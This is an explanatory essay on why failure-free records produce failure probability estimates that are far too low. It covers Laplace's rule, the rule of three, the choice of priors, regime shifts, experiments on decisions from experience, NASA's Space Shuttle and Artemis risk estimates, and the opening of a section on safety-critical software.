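# Overconfidence from a failure-free record: how a narrow run of experience yields failure probabilities that are far too low

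## What a record without failures can show

A failure-free record is a run of trials, hours, miles or years in which a particular failure did not occur. Engineers, doctors, investors and regulators use such records to judge how likely the failure is. They often have little other evidence, since there is usually no direct evidence of a rare failure until it happens. The inference is sound in principle, because each trial without a failure is evidence against failures being common. How strong that evidence is depends on assumptions that nobody can test from the record alone, and when those assumptions are wrong, the estimate can be too low by a factor of ten, a thousand or more.

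The failure probability is the chance of failure per trial (or per hour, mile or year) under the conditions the system will actually meet. Nobody observes it directly. A reasoner starts with a prior, the probabilities they give to its possible values before looking at the record, and uses Bayes' rule to get a posterior, the probabilities they give afterwards. They multiply the prior probability of each value by the chance of seeing the record if that value were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a valve is equally likely to be sound, in which case it never sticks, or faulty, in which case it has a 1% chance of sticking on each use. A sound valve is certain to get through 100 uses without sticking, and a faulty one has a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of doing so. After 100 clean uses, the probability that the valve is faulty has fallen from 50% to 0.37/1.37, or about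 27%.

Probabilities reached in this way may still be poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often things happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 1% chance, about 1% of them happen. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the example of software that reads eye scans. If the software is calibrated, half of the retinas it rates at 50% are diseased, and so are 80% of those it rates at 80%. Small probabilities are hard to check like this. Someone who puts the chance of a failure at 1 in 100,000 would need several hundred thousand trials to check the figure, and people who quote such figures rarely have that many. Bayesian reasoners can prove that they should expect to be calibrated in the long run, but the proof assumes their own prior.

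### Two rules for zero failures

The oldest formula for the problem is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774. It assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that someone who already knows the failure probability learns nothing about the next trial from the outcome of the last one. It also needs a prior, and Laplace used a uniform one, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first trial.

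Suppose a reasoner starts with a uniform prior over a system's failure probability q, from 0 to 1. For a given q, the chance of n failure-free trials in a row is (1 − q)^n. Averaging this over the prior gives 1/(n + 1), the chance the reasoner assigns in advance to n failure-free trials. The chance of n + 1 failure-free trials is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the system will get through one more trial after n failure-free ones, (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance that it fails is 1/(n + 2). After 1,000 failure-free trials, that is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%.

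This estimate is more cautious than it looks. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, point out that on Laplace's assumptions a run of n successes gives only an even chance that the next n + 1 trials will all succeed. They quote the Victorian mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who found this at odds with common sense and concluded that such probabilities are "merely minima", which other knowledge can raise. Someone who understands why the sun rises has better grounds for confidence than someone who has only counted sunrises. But other knowledge can also lower these probabilities.

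A second rule gives the highest failure probability that a clean record leaves plausible. Statisticians usually set this limit at the probability q for which n trials would produce no failures only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, q is close to 3/n once n passes about 30, hence the name "rule of three". For 1,000 trials the upper bound is about 0.3%, the figure that Aronson gives in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* for a side effect that no patient in a trial of 1,000 has suffered.

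In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They took well-known published series of appendix and gall bladder removals, none of which included a major vascular injury that caused death or the loss of a limb, and calculated the upper bound on the risk of such an injury for each series. The bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12%. A bound of 12% corresponds to about 25 patients, which is very few for judging a technique safe.

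An observed failure rate of zero also doesn't come close to establishing a true rate of zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that with a failure probability of 0.5%, a thousand trials all pass about 0.67% of the time, which is rare enough that a clean record counts as evidence against that probability. But with a failure probability of 0.1%, all thousand pass 37% of the time, so a record of that length barely distinguishes a 0.1% failure rate from zero.

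The posterior mean is the right figure for the chance that something happens on the next trial, while the upper bound shows how high the failure probability might be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates the difference with the case of Smith's newborn daughter. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives, and her parents needed to know how likely it was that the result was a false positive. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% on the false-positive rate. Since only about one baby in 250,000 has the disorder, that rate implies a 1.8% chance that she was ill. The posterior mean, 1 in 14,000 under a prior that drew on medical experts' advice, implies 5.3%. The observed rate of zero would have made her illness certain.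 People adopt the bound out of caution, but here it made the chance of illness look about a third as large as the mean did.

### How much the prior decides

People with different reasonable priors soon come to similar answers once a record contains a fair number of failures, but they may not if it contains none. The usual priors for this problem are the beta distributions, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). Winkler and colleagues treat such a prior as equivalent to having already seen a failures in a + b trials. A run of n clean trials adds n to b and leaves a unchanged, so the chance of failure on the next trial becomes a/(a + b + n). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), which gives Laplace's 1/(n + 2).

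For large n the answer is roughly a/n. The reasoner chose a before seeing anything, and no length of clean record will correct it.

A Beta(0.01, 1) prior puts the chance of failure on the first trial at about 1%, which seems cautious. After a thousand trials without a failure, the chance of failure on the next trial is 0.01/1,001.01, or about 1 in 100,000. A Beta(1, 100) prior starts at exactly the same chance but ends at 1 in 1,101, about ninety times higher. The results differ because the two priors spread their probability differently. Beta(0.01, 1) puts half of its weight on failure probabilities below 10^−30, so a reasoner who holds it has nearly assumed safety from the start, and the clean record removes most of the remaining doubt. A single failure on the next trial would raise that reasoner's estimate a hundredfold, to about 0.1%.

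In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a prior that goes further in this direction. It gives probability one half to the hypothesis that exceptions never occur and spreads the other half uniformly. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that after n clean trials, the probability that failure is possible has dropped to 1/(n + 2). If it is possible, the chance that it happens next is also 1/(n + 2). The product is 1/(n + 2)², about one in a million for n = 1,000. Haldane thought this a more reasonable measure of how far to trust an induction. His view is defensible for a law of arithmetic. Wagenmakers and colleagues cite Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which computers have verified up to 4 × 10^18. It is plausible that the conjecture has no exceptions, but much harder to defend the claim that a machine with parts that wear will never fail.

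| Prior | Chance of failure on the first trial | Chance after 1,000 clean trials | Failures expected in the next 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1 in 1,002 | 100 |
| Beta(1, 100) | 1% | 1 in 1,101 | 91 |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1% | 1 in 100,101 | 1 |
| Haldane's, half on "never" | 25% | 1 in 1,004,004 | 0.1 |

Statisticians often use a "noninformative" prior, meant to have no material effect on the posterior, to keep their own opinions out of the result. But with zero failures, every prior materially affects the posterior. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, after a report of 167 patients without a serious reaction. Symmetric priors, which favour neither high nor low values, produce 95% bounds on the risk of such a reaction that range from 1.8% down to practically zero. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009),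 in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one named after Zellner agree with the rule of three.

Winkler and colleagues prefer to put real knowledge into the prior. The old contrast agent caused 15 serious reactions per 10,000 patients, so they centre the prior for the new one at 0.15%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimate is 0.022%. This is better than pretending to know nothing, but the example also shows how difficult the problem is. If the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that the new agent is safer, yet the estimate fell to about a seventh of its starting value, because the fitted prior has an a of only 0.042.

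### A worked example with two regimes

Every calculation so far has assumed that observations are independent. But many real records come from a single trajectory, a continuous history in which each situation follows from the last, so successive observations resemble one another. A regime is a set of conditions that persists for a time and under which the failure probability stays roughly the same. A system with just two regimes is enough to show how calculations that assume independence can go wrong.

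The system cannot fail in the mild regime. In the harsh regime, it fails on 10% of steps and keeps running after each failure. After each step, it switches to the other regime with probability 1/2,000, so it stays in each regime for 2,000 steps on average. The system starts in the mild regime, and an observer watches it for 1,000 steps.

The chance that it stays in the mild regime for all 1,000 steps is (1,999/2,000)^1,000, or 60.6%. In a few other histories, it enters the harsh regime near the end, or leaves it quickly, and no failure occurs. Including these, the observer has a 61% chance of seeing a record without failures.

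An observer who assumes independence and a uniform prior now puts the failure probability at 1/1,002 and expects about 100 failures in the next 100,000 steps. By the rule of three, the upper limit is 300. But the system will spend close to half of those steps in the harsh regime, so its average failure probability is near 5% and the expected number of failures is about 4,950, which is 50 times the observer's estimate. With the Beta(0.01, 1) prior, the observer expects a single failure, which is too low by a factor of 5,000. With Haldane's prior, the estimate is too low by a factor of 50,000.

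Laplace's rule overestimates the risk of failure on the next step. After a thousand steps without a failure, the system is almost certainly still in the mild regime, and the true chance of failure on step 1,001 is about 0.05%, half of what the rule gives. But over the next thousand steps, the observer expects one failure, when the true expected number is about 19. Someone who checked these forecasts one step at a time would see nothing wrong until the regime changed.

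The observer calculates correctly but uses a misspecified model, a statistical model whose possible explanations do not include the true one. The uniform prior covers only constant failure probabilities, so it leaves out a probability that is zero for now and 10% later. Further steps without a failure make the observer more confident that this constant rate is low, but they show only that the first switch has not happened yet. Even a thousand steps in the mild regime give no information about how high the failure probability is in the other regime.

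Independent runs would have exposed this quickly. Suppose the observer picks each run's starting regime by tossing a fair coin. A run of 1,000 steps is then failure-free about 31% of the time, and ten such runs are all failure-free about 7 times in a million. Ten runs of only 100 steps each would all be failure-free about once in 1,500 attempts, so the gain does not come from the extra steps. But if the observer started all ten short runs in the mild regime, they would all be failure-free 64% of the time, about as often as a single 1,000-step run started there. Repeated runs serve as an external check, evidence that does not come from the same record or rest on the same assumptions, only if their starting conditions vary.

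### Why most observers have seen nothing

Even without regimes, most people exposed to a rare risk have clean records. At a failure probability of 5% per trial, 46% of people see no failure in 15 trials (0.95^15). At 1%, the share is 86%. More than half of observers will have seen no failure until the number of trials each has had reaches about 0.7 divided by the failure probability. We should therefore expect to find many experienced people who have never had a problem with a rare risk, and their agreement means little unless somebody adds up their trials.

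In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues measured what people do in this position. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles for small sums of real money. Each student faced three of the six pairs. Half read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble. Pressing a button produced a random outcome from its gamble, and students could press the buttons as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real.

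The students drew a median of only 15 times per problem, across both buttons. In one problem, a button paid 32 points a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing, and 18 of 25 students never saw the 32. Averaged over the problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability would predict. Some of this shortfall follows from probability alone. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event, about 392 will see the event once or not at all, although the expected number is two.

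The problem closest to a safety decision offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from the buttons. All 12 students who saw the big loss in fewer than 10% of their draws took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it in at least 10%. These groups are small, but the pattern held in the other problems where the comparison was possible. Recent draws also seemed to influence choices more. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

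Hertwig and colleagues said the students chose as if they underweighted rare events, and called for a separate theory of decisions from experience. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, thought this premature. They reanalysed the data and ran a replication with 46 students at Ben-Gurion University, whom they also asked to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely tracked the frequencies each student had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. On this account, the students judged their own samples accurately, but the samples themselves could be misleading. If 100 people each draw eight times from a gamble with a 2.5% chance of a prize, about 82 of them will see only zeros, and they can't learn from those draws that the prize exists, however well they judge them.

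Later evidence falls between the two positions, nearer to Fox and Hadar's. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 participants. When people could stop sampling when they liked, the median sample was 20 draws, or 14 when one option was safe and the other risky, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. Choices from experience and from description differed by 9.7 percentage points on average. The gap was about 20 points when one option was risky and the other safe, and it widened as the rare outcome grew rarer. With two risky options, it almost vanished on the same measure. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but sampling error does not fully explain it, because a gap remained even when the frequencies people had seen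 were within 10% of the true probabilities. The evidence for a recency effect is weaker than it looked in 2004. Of 21 studies, ten found the effect, nine did not, and two found that early draws counted for more.

### How a clean record misleads

The buttons gave the students nearly ideal conditions for learning the odds. The draws were independent, the odds never changed, and another draw took only a click. The students' problem was that they made too few draws, which a longer record would fix. A longer record helps less with the other ways in which a failure-free record can mislead.

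When trials depend on one another, as in the two-regime system or in software tests with similar inputs, the number of trials overstates the amount of evidence, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

Unvisited conditions are a problem even when every draw is independent. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) studies how common a category can be and still not have appeared in a sample. Its model can be applied to a system that may meet any of M known conditions in a session, each with its own fixed probability. After n sessions, one can say with 95% confidence that no unmet condition has a probability above log(M/0.05)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. With M = 1 this is the rule of three. With 1,000 sessions and 10,000 conditions, the bound is 1.2%, four times the rule-of-three bound,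 so a system that always fails in one unmet condition could have a perfect record and still fail about once in 80 sessions. If the number of conditions has no known limit, Colombi and colleagues prove that no useful bound set before seeing the data can hold in every case, although bounds that use the observed counts can still work.

When conditions change, a record without failures is no longer a reliable guide to the future. Machine learning researchers call such a change distribution shift, and Rudner and Toner illustrate it with a self-driving car that learned on the roads of San Francisco and then meets snow in Boston. Engineers can prepare for snow fairly easily if they foresee it, but nobody can foresee every shift. A model that was well calibrated in the laboratory may not stay so on data that differ meaningfully from its training data.

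A selection effect is a distortion that arises because some histories would have left nobody to record them. If a failure would have killed every possible observer, every observer who looks back will find a record without failures, whether the probability of failure was one in a billion or one in two.

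## The Space Shuttle before Challenger

Between April 1981 and January 1986, NASA flew the Space Shuttle 24 times without losing a vehicle or a crew. On the 25th flight, on 28 January 1986, the orbiter Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch and all seven people aboard died. The two solid-fuel boosters that helped launch the Shuttle were made of segments stacked end to end, with rubber seals called O-rings in the joints. On that flight, a jet of hot gas escaped from one joint and reached the external fuel tank.

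The physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, found that estimates of the danger within NASA differed by a factor of a thousand. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. Accounts of the official figure differ, and in 1996 NASA's director of shuttle operations, Bryan O'Connor, gave it as 1 in 10,000 in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The 24 flights before Challenger were too few to distinguish either of these low figures from the engineers' estimate.

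### What 24 flights could decide

If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 per flight is right, the chance that 24 flights in a row succeed is 0.99999^24, or 99.98%. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 is right, the chance is 0.99^24, or 79%. The first number is 1.27 times the second, so the clean record favoured the managers' figure only very slightly. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely before the first flight should have given the managers' figure a probability of 56% after the 24th. It would have taken about 300 flights without a loss to favour the managers' figure by 20 to 1. The Shuttle made 135 flights in all, and two of them ended in disaster.

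The record of 24 successful flights was also compatible with much higher risks, so counting flights could not have produced an estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the risk of losing a flight were 1 in 10, all 24 would succeed 8% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the risk, which the rule of three approximates, is about 12%, and Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 26 chance of losing the 25th flight.

A loss is much stronger evidence than a success. The loss of Challenger was a thousand times more likely under the engineers' figure than under the managers'. Someone who had started by favouring the managers' figure by 1,000 to 1 would have favoured it by about 1,270 to 1 after 24 successful flights, and by about 1.3 to 1 after the accident.

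The history of other rockets provided better evidence. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who was responsible for protecting people on the ground from stray rockets, had reviewed all previous flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25. Many rockets fail in their first few flights, before engineers have found the design errors, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure for a mature design. He thought special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. Since the Shuttle had two boosters, even a failure rate of 1 in 100 per booster would destroy about one flight in 50.

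NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no crews. Crewed vehicles do get more care, but Feynman had already allowed for this, and the officials had no data to justify a larger allowance. The officials wrote that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noted that they rejected historical failure rates while appealing to NASA's own historical success.

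### Where the low figure came from

NASA had turned against numerical risk estimates during the Apollo programme. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that one analysis had put Apollo's chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Apollo's success then seemed to prove the decision right, and the Shuttle's designers relied on careful engineering and qualitative reviews.

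NASA could not avoid numerical estimates altogether, because the Shuttle was due to launch the Galileo probe and an accident might scatter the plutonium in the probe's power supply. The first study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA set this figure aside and, as an "engineering judgment", "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected that the study had gathered failure data and then disregarded it, with "no quantitative justification at all" for the numbers it used instead. The Johnson Space Center, which ran the Shuttle programme, later did its own analysis and put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

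Analysts at the time could make better estimates with the data they had. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, lists the early estimates for the whole vehicle. In 1982 the J. H. Wiggins Company used engineering judgment to put the risk of losing a crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later R. K. Weatherwax relied more on historical data and got about 1 in 35. At that rate, the chance of 24 flights without a loss is about 50%, so the record up to January 1986 was consistent with Weatherwax's figure. Even without hindsight, a manager in 1983 could have seen that his estimate relied more on data than the Wiggins estimate did.

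Estimates for the main engines were just as far apart, even though the engines had a record of failures. They had failed seriously about 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of that time, so the engineers were clearly removing faults. Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so one surprise in 250,000 seconds means a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting faults that the engineers knew about but hadn't yet fixed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put the total chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put it at 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again gave 1 in 100,000.

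### Flying with known damage

The clean record did most harm in NASA's pre-launch reviews. After several flights, engineers found O-rings eroded by hot gas and signs that gas had blown past them. This damage was a precursor, a lesser event that shows how a failure could happen. The design did not allow for any erosion, but reviewers often accepted a risk because an earlier flight had survived it, and Feynman found that their standards slipped a little further each time. He compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

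A joint's survival despite damage is some evidence that it is strong, since a weak joint would be more likely to have failed already. Feynman objected that nobody understood why the erosion happened. It was worse on some flights and joints than on others, and NASA could not explain why, so NASA had no grounds for assuming that the worst damage so far was close to the worst possible.

Feynman's best-known example is the "safety factor of three". On flight 51-C, in January 1985, gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Officials divided the second depth by the first and concluded that they had a safety factor of three. A safety factor is the ratio of the load that would break a structure to the load its designers expect it to carry, and the structure should suffer no damage under the expected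 load. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the first ordinary traffic, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The officials had compared the damage that would make a ring fail with the damage they happened to have seen, and that ratio did not show how deep the next erosion would be.

NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion that matched the depth seen on 51-C. The modellers calculated the heat from a jet of gas striking the ring, then assumed that erosion rose with the 0.58 power of that heat, an exponent from a line fitted to data on a similar material. Some of those data points were twice the fitted value and others were half of it, so this error alone could plausibly make the erosion twice as deep as predicted. The strength of the jet also depended on unpredictable holes in the joint's putty. Blow-by had also shown that a ring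 could leak without eroding through.

NASA changed what counted as a failure for the engines' turbine blades. Its original rule came from the Federal Aviation Administration, which counted a cracked blade as a failure. The rule required two sample engines each to run without failure for twice the time to be certified. NASA first applied the rule to components instead of whole engines. Then, after finding cracks in one set of blades at 1,375 seconds of equivalent full-power running, it made that time the limit for all blades, without halving it. The last inspection of that set to find no cracks had been at 1,100 seconds, and later experiments produced cracks as early as 1,150. Finally, some argued that only a fully broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

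Feynman conceded that inspecting for cracks between flights might have been enough, since three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades and none had broken off. But a record of broken blades alone would have shown no failures, even though about two thirds of the blade sets tested past 1,375 seconds had cracks.

### The flights left off the chart

The forecast for Challenger's launch was much colder than for any earlier flight. Cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape and seal a gap. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying. In the discussion with NASA that followed, participants compared temperatures for the flights that had suffered O-ring damage and saw no convincing pattern.

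*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) reanalysed the data from before the accident. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights. Seven of these flights had heat damage to the main O-rings in the joints between booster segments, at launch temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 degrees Fahrenheit (12 to 24°C). The coldest flight had three damaged rings, the warmest had two, and the others had one each. These seven flights alone do not clearly show that cold made damage more likely.

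The other 16 flights had no such damage, and all launched at 66 degrees or above. So all four flights below 66 degrees had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. People had left out the undamaged flights because nothing had gone wrong on them, but those flights are needed to work out how often warm flights escape damage.

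Dalal and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard model of how a probability varies with some condition. If p is the chance of damage to any one of the six main O-rings and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their fit was log(p/(1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t. At 70 degrees this gives p = 5%, or about 0.3 damaged rings per flight. At 31 degrees, the temperature when Challenger launched, it gives 82%, or about five rings out of six. They then estimated the chances that gas would get past the main ring and erode the backup ring until it failed. Combining these steps, they put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31 degrees at 13% or more, compared with about 2% if NASA had waited until it was 60 degrees.

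These figures depend on extrapolation. The coldest earlier launch was 22 degrees warmer than Challenger's, and a curve that fits between 53 and 81 degrees may be badly wrong at 31. But NASA also had no flight experience to suggest that 31 degrees was safe, and the trend in the data suggested that it was not. The 24 successes correspond to the milder regime in the two-regime example.

The damage can also be used to test the managers' figure without considering temperature. About 30% of flights had damaged O-rings in these joints. If the joints were to destroy only one flight in 100,000, only about one in 30,000 damaged flights could end in disaster. NASA had seen seven damaged flights, all of which returned safely. By the same 95% standard as before, that record rules out only a chance of disaster above about 35% per damaged flight.

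### What NASA calculated afterwards

At the end of the programme, NASA's safety office at Johnson used its latest probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. This kind of model lists the sequences of events that could destroy a vehicle, estimates the probability of each and adds them up. The published figures vary a little between versions. collectSPACE reported a risk of 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, ending with the one that destroyed Challenger. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) describes the analysis, and *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) quotes its figures as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 by STS-133, in 2011.

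By the figures collectSPACE reported, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing its first 24 shuttle flights without a loss. Either NASA was lucky or the model is too pessimistic about the early years. It may be too pessimistic because its builders knew which parts had caused the two accidents. Still, the figures are not absurd, because they imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, and at that rate there would be one loss or none about a quarter of the time.

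Hamlin also found that the risk hardly improved during those 25 flights. It fell in steps, mostly after accidents had shown people what to fix. A clean record can therefore also slow improvement. Rockets that fail often tend to improve quickly, because their makers remove each fault as it appears. In the 2014 version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the chance of losing a launch vehicle typically halves over about 40 flights. The early Shuttle also had faults, but no failure had yet forced NASA to correct them.

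Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the actual risk before the 25th flight, in January 1986, was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have found. If the actual risk was about 1 in 10, assessors would have arrived at about 1 in 50. One of the researchers calculated this ratio by taking the retrospective model and replacing its early probabilities for booster failure and debris strikes during ascent, the two kinds of accident that later happened, with the much lower values from the end of the programme. The factor of five is therefore a judgment about what assessors would have missed.

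| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| Wiggins, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 97.6% to 99.8% |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 | 79% |
| Detailed assessment in 1986, as reconstructed | about 1 in 50 | 62% |
| Weatherwax, 1983 | about 1 in 35 | 50% |
| NASA in retrospect | about 1 in 10 | 8% |

The managers' figure was too low by a factor of about 10,000. A careful assessment would have reduced that error by a factor of 2,000, leaving an estimate still too low by a factor of five. Weatherwax's estimate, based on a count of past rocket failures, was closer still, probably because such a count includes failures whose causes nobody had foreseen.

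Benjamin and colleagues call the remaining risks "unknown and underappreciated", and they attribute both Shuttle accidents to underappreciated ones. Engineers knew before Challenger that O-rings could fail in the cold, and they knew before the loss of Columbia in 2003 that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues believe NASA underestimated both dangers largely because of "overconfidence resulting from prior successes", and partly because it had not properly validated its models.

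Columbia also shows that risk can rise during a run of successes. Starting with flight STS-88 in 1998, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a federal directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and total risk rose by about 80%, according to the retrospective model. Meanwhile, NASA's official estimates of risk were falling. Before Columbia's last flight, an audit notice in SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* put the risk of a catastrophic failure during launch at 1 in 556, down from 1 in 78 in 1986. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding blame much of the optimism in the Shuttle studies of the 1990s on their neglect of human causes, such as poor testing and unchecked errors, which account for most launch failures.

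Some other systems show gaps of a similar size. The 2014 version of Benjamin and colleagues' paper puts the initial risk at about three times the known risk for the American Atlas rocket and about ten times for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, which engineers had developed in great haste. The Delta rocket had almost no gap. Its makers had started from the older Thor rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

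### How NASA states crew risk now

If the true risk of a new vehicle is usually several times the calculated risk, a vehicle whose calculated risk is just within the safety limit probably exceeds that limit in practice. NASA's System Safety Handbook therefore calls for a margin between the calculated risk and the limit. In 2014 the agency's independent safety panel asked for "a healthy margin" on the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule, which now carry astronauts towards the Moon in the Artemis programme.

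In March 2026, NASA's inspector general reported the agency's limits on the risk of losing a crew during the first two Artemis landing missions. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*, the limits are 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. These are the highest risks NASA will accept, although some news reports presented them as estimates. If the true risk were five times the calculated risk, the same factor as for the Shuttle, the calculated risk for the whole mission would have to be no more than 1 in 150 to meet the limit. A calculated risk of 1 in 30 would mean a true risk of 1 in 6.

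NASA published no estimate of the risk for Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. KRDO noted that the agency had shared such figures in the Shuttle era, and had put the risk to Orion at 1 in 125 for the uncrewed Artemis I flight of 2022. Wall (2026), in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, reports the explanation John Honeycutt, chair of the mission management team, gave before the launch. He said that new rockets have succeeded on about half of their first flights, and that a programme that flew regularly might expect about a 1 in 50 chance of failure on its second or third. He placed Artemis II somewhere in between, because more than three years had passed since Artemis I. NASA had calculated probabilities of losing the crew, but Honeycutt was "not sure we understand what they mean". In the models, the biggest danger was strikes by tiny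 meteoroids and orbital debris, while NASA's last two disasters had begun during the climb to orbit.

Honeycutt's caution is an improvement on the estimate of 1 in 100,000, and any single number based on one earlier flight would have been unreliable. But without a published estimate, outsiders can't compare the risk with the limit or tell how much margin NASA has left.

Artemis II also flew after a precursor, the unexpected damage to Orion's heat shield on Artemis I. After an investigation, NASA decided to fly the same design with a crew and to change the flight path slightly to protect the shield. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who served on an independent review of the problem, called it "a deviant heat shield" in an interview that KQ2 carried, but believed that NASA understood what had gone wrong. In the O-ring reviews, by contrast, NASA had neither explained the damage nor changed conditions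 to prevent it.

The crew returned safely, and in October NASA (2026) reported that further analysis had confirmed that the shield performed as expected. The safe return alone is weak evidence of low risk, because it was only 1.1 times as likely if the risk was 1 in 100 as if it was 1 in 10. The shield's condition is more informative, because engineers could compare it with what they expected from their explanation of the earlier damage.

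## Control software for reactors and aircraft

The most critical software is one of the hardest cases for learning from a failure-free record. Engineers can run a program thousands of times a day before anyone's life depends on it, while a Space Shuttle flew only a few times a year. But the failure probabilities these programs must meet are too low for any feasible number of tests to confirm, and the tests may not be independent.

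Programs also fail differently from machine parts, which wear out. A program contains its design faults from the start and fails when an input triggers one, so its failure probability depends on how often such inputs turn up in use. An engineer who is unsure about a beam can make it twice as strong as necessary, but software has no comparable margin, because a tiny change in the input can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

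### A billion hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliners sets a target for each critical system of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours over 30 years, so a system that just meets the target still has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in the fleet, and each aircraft has many such systems. The guidance formally excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that if the figure comes from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, it has to cover every kind of failure.

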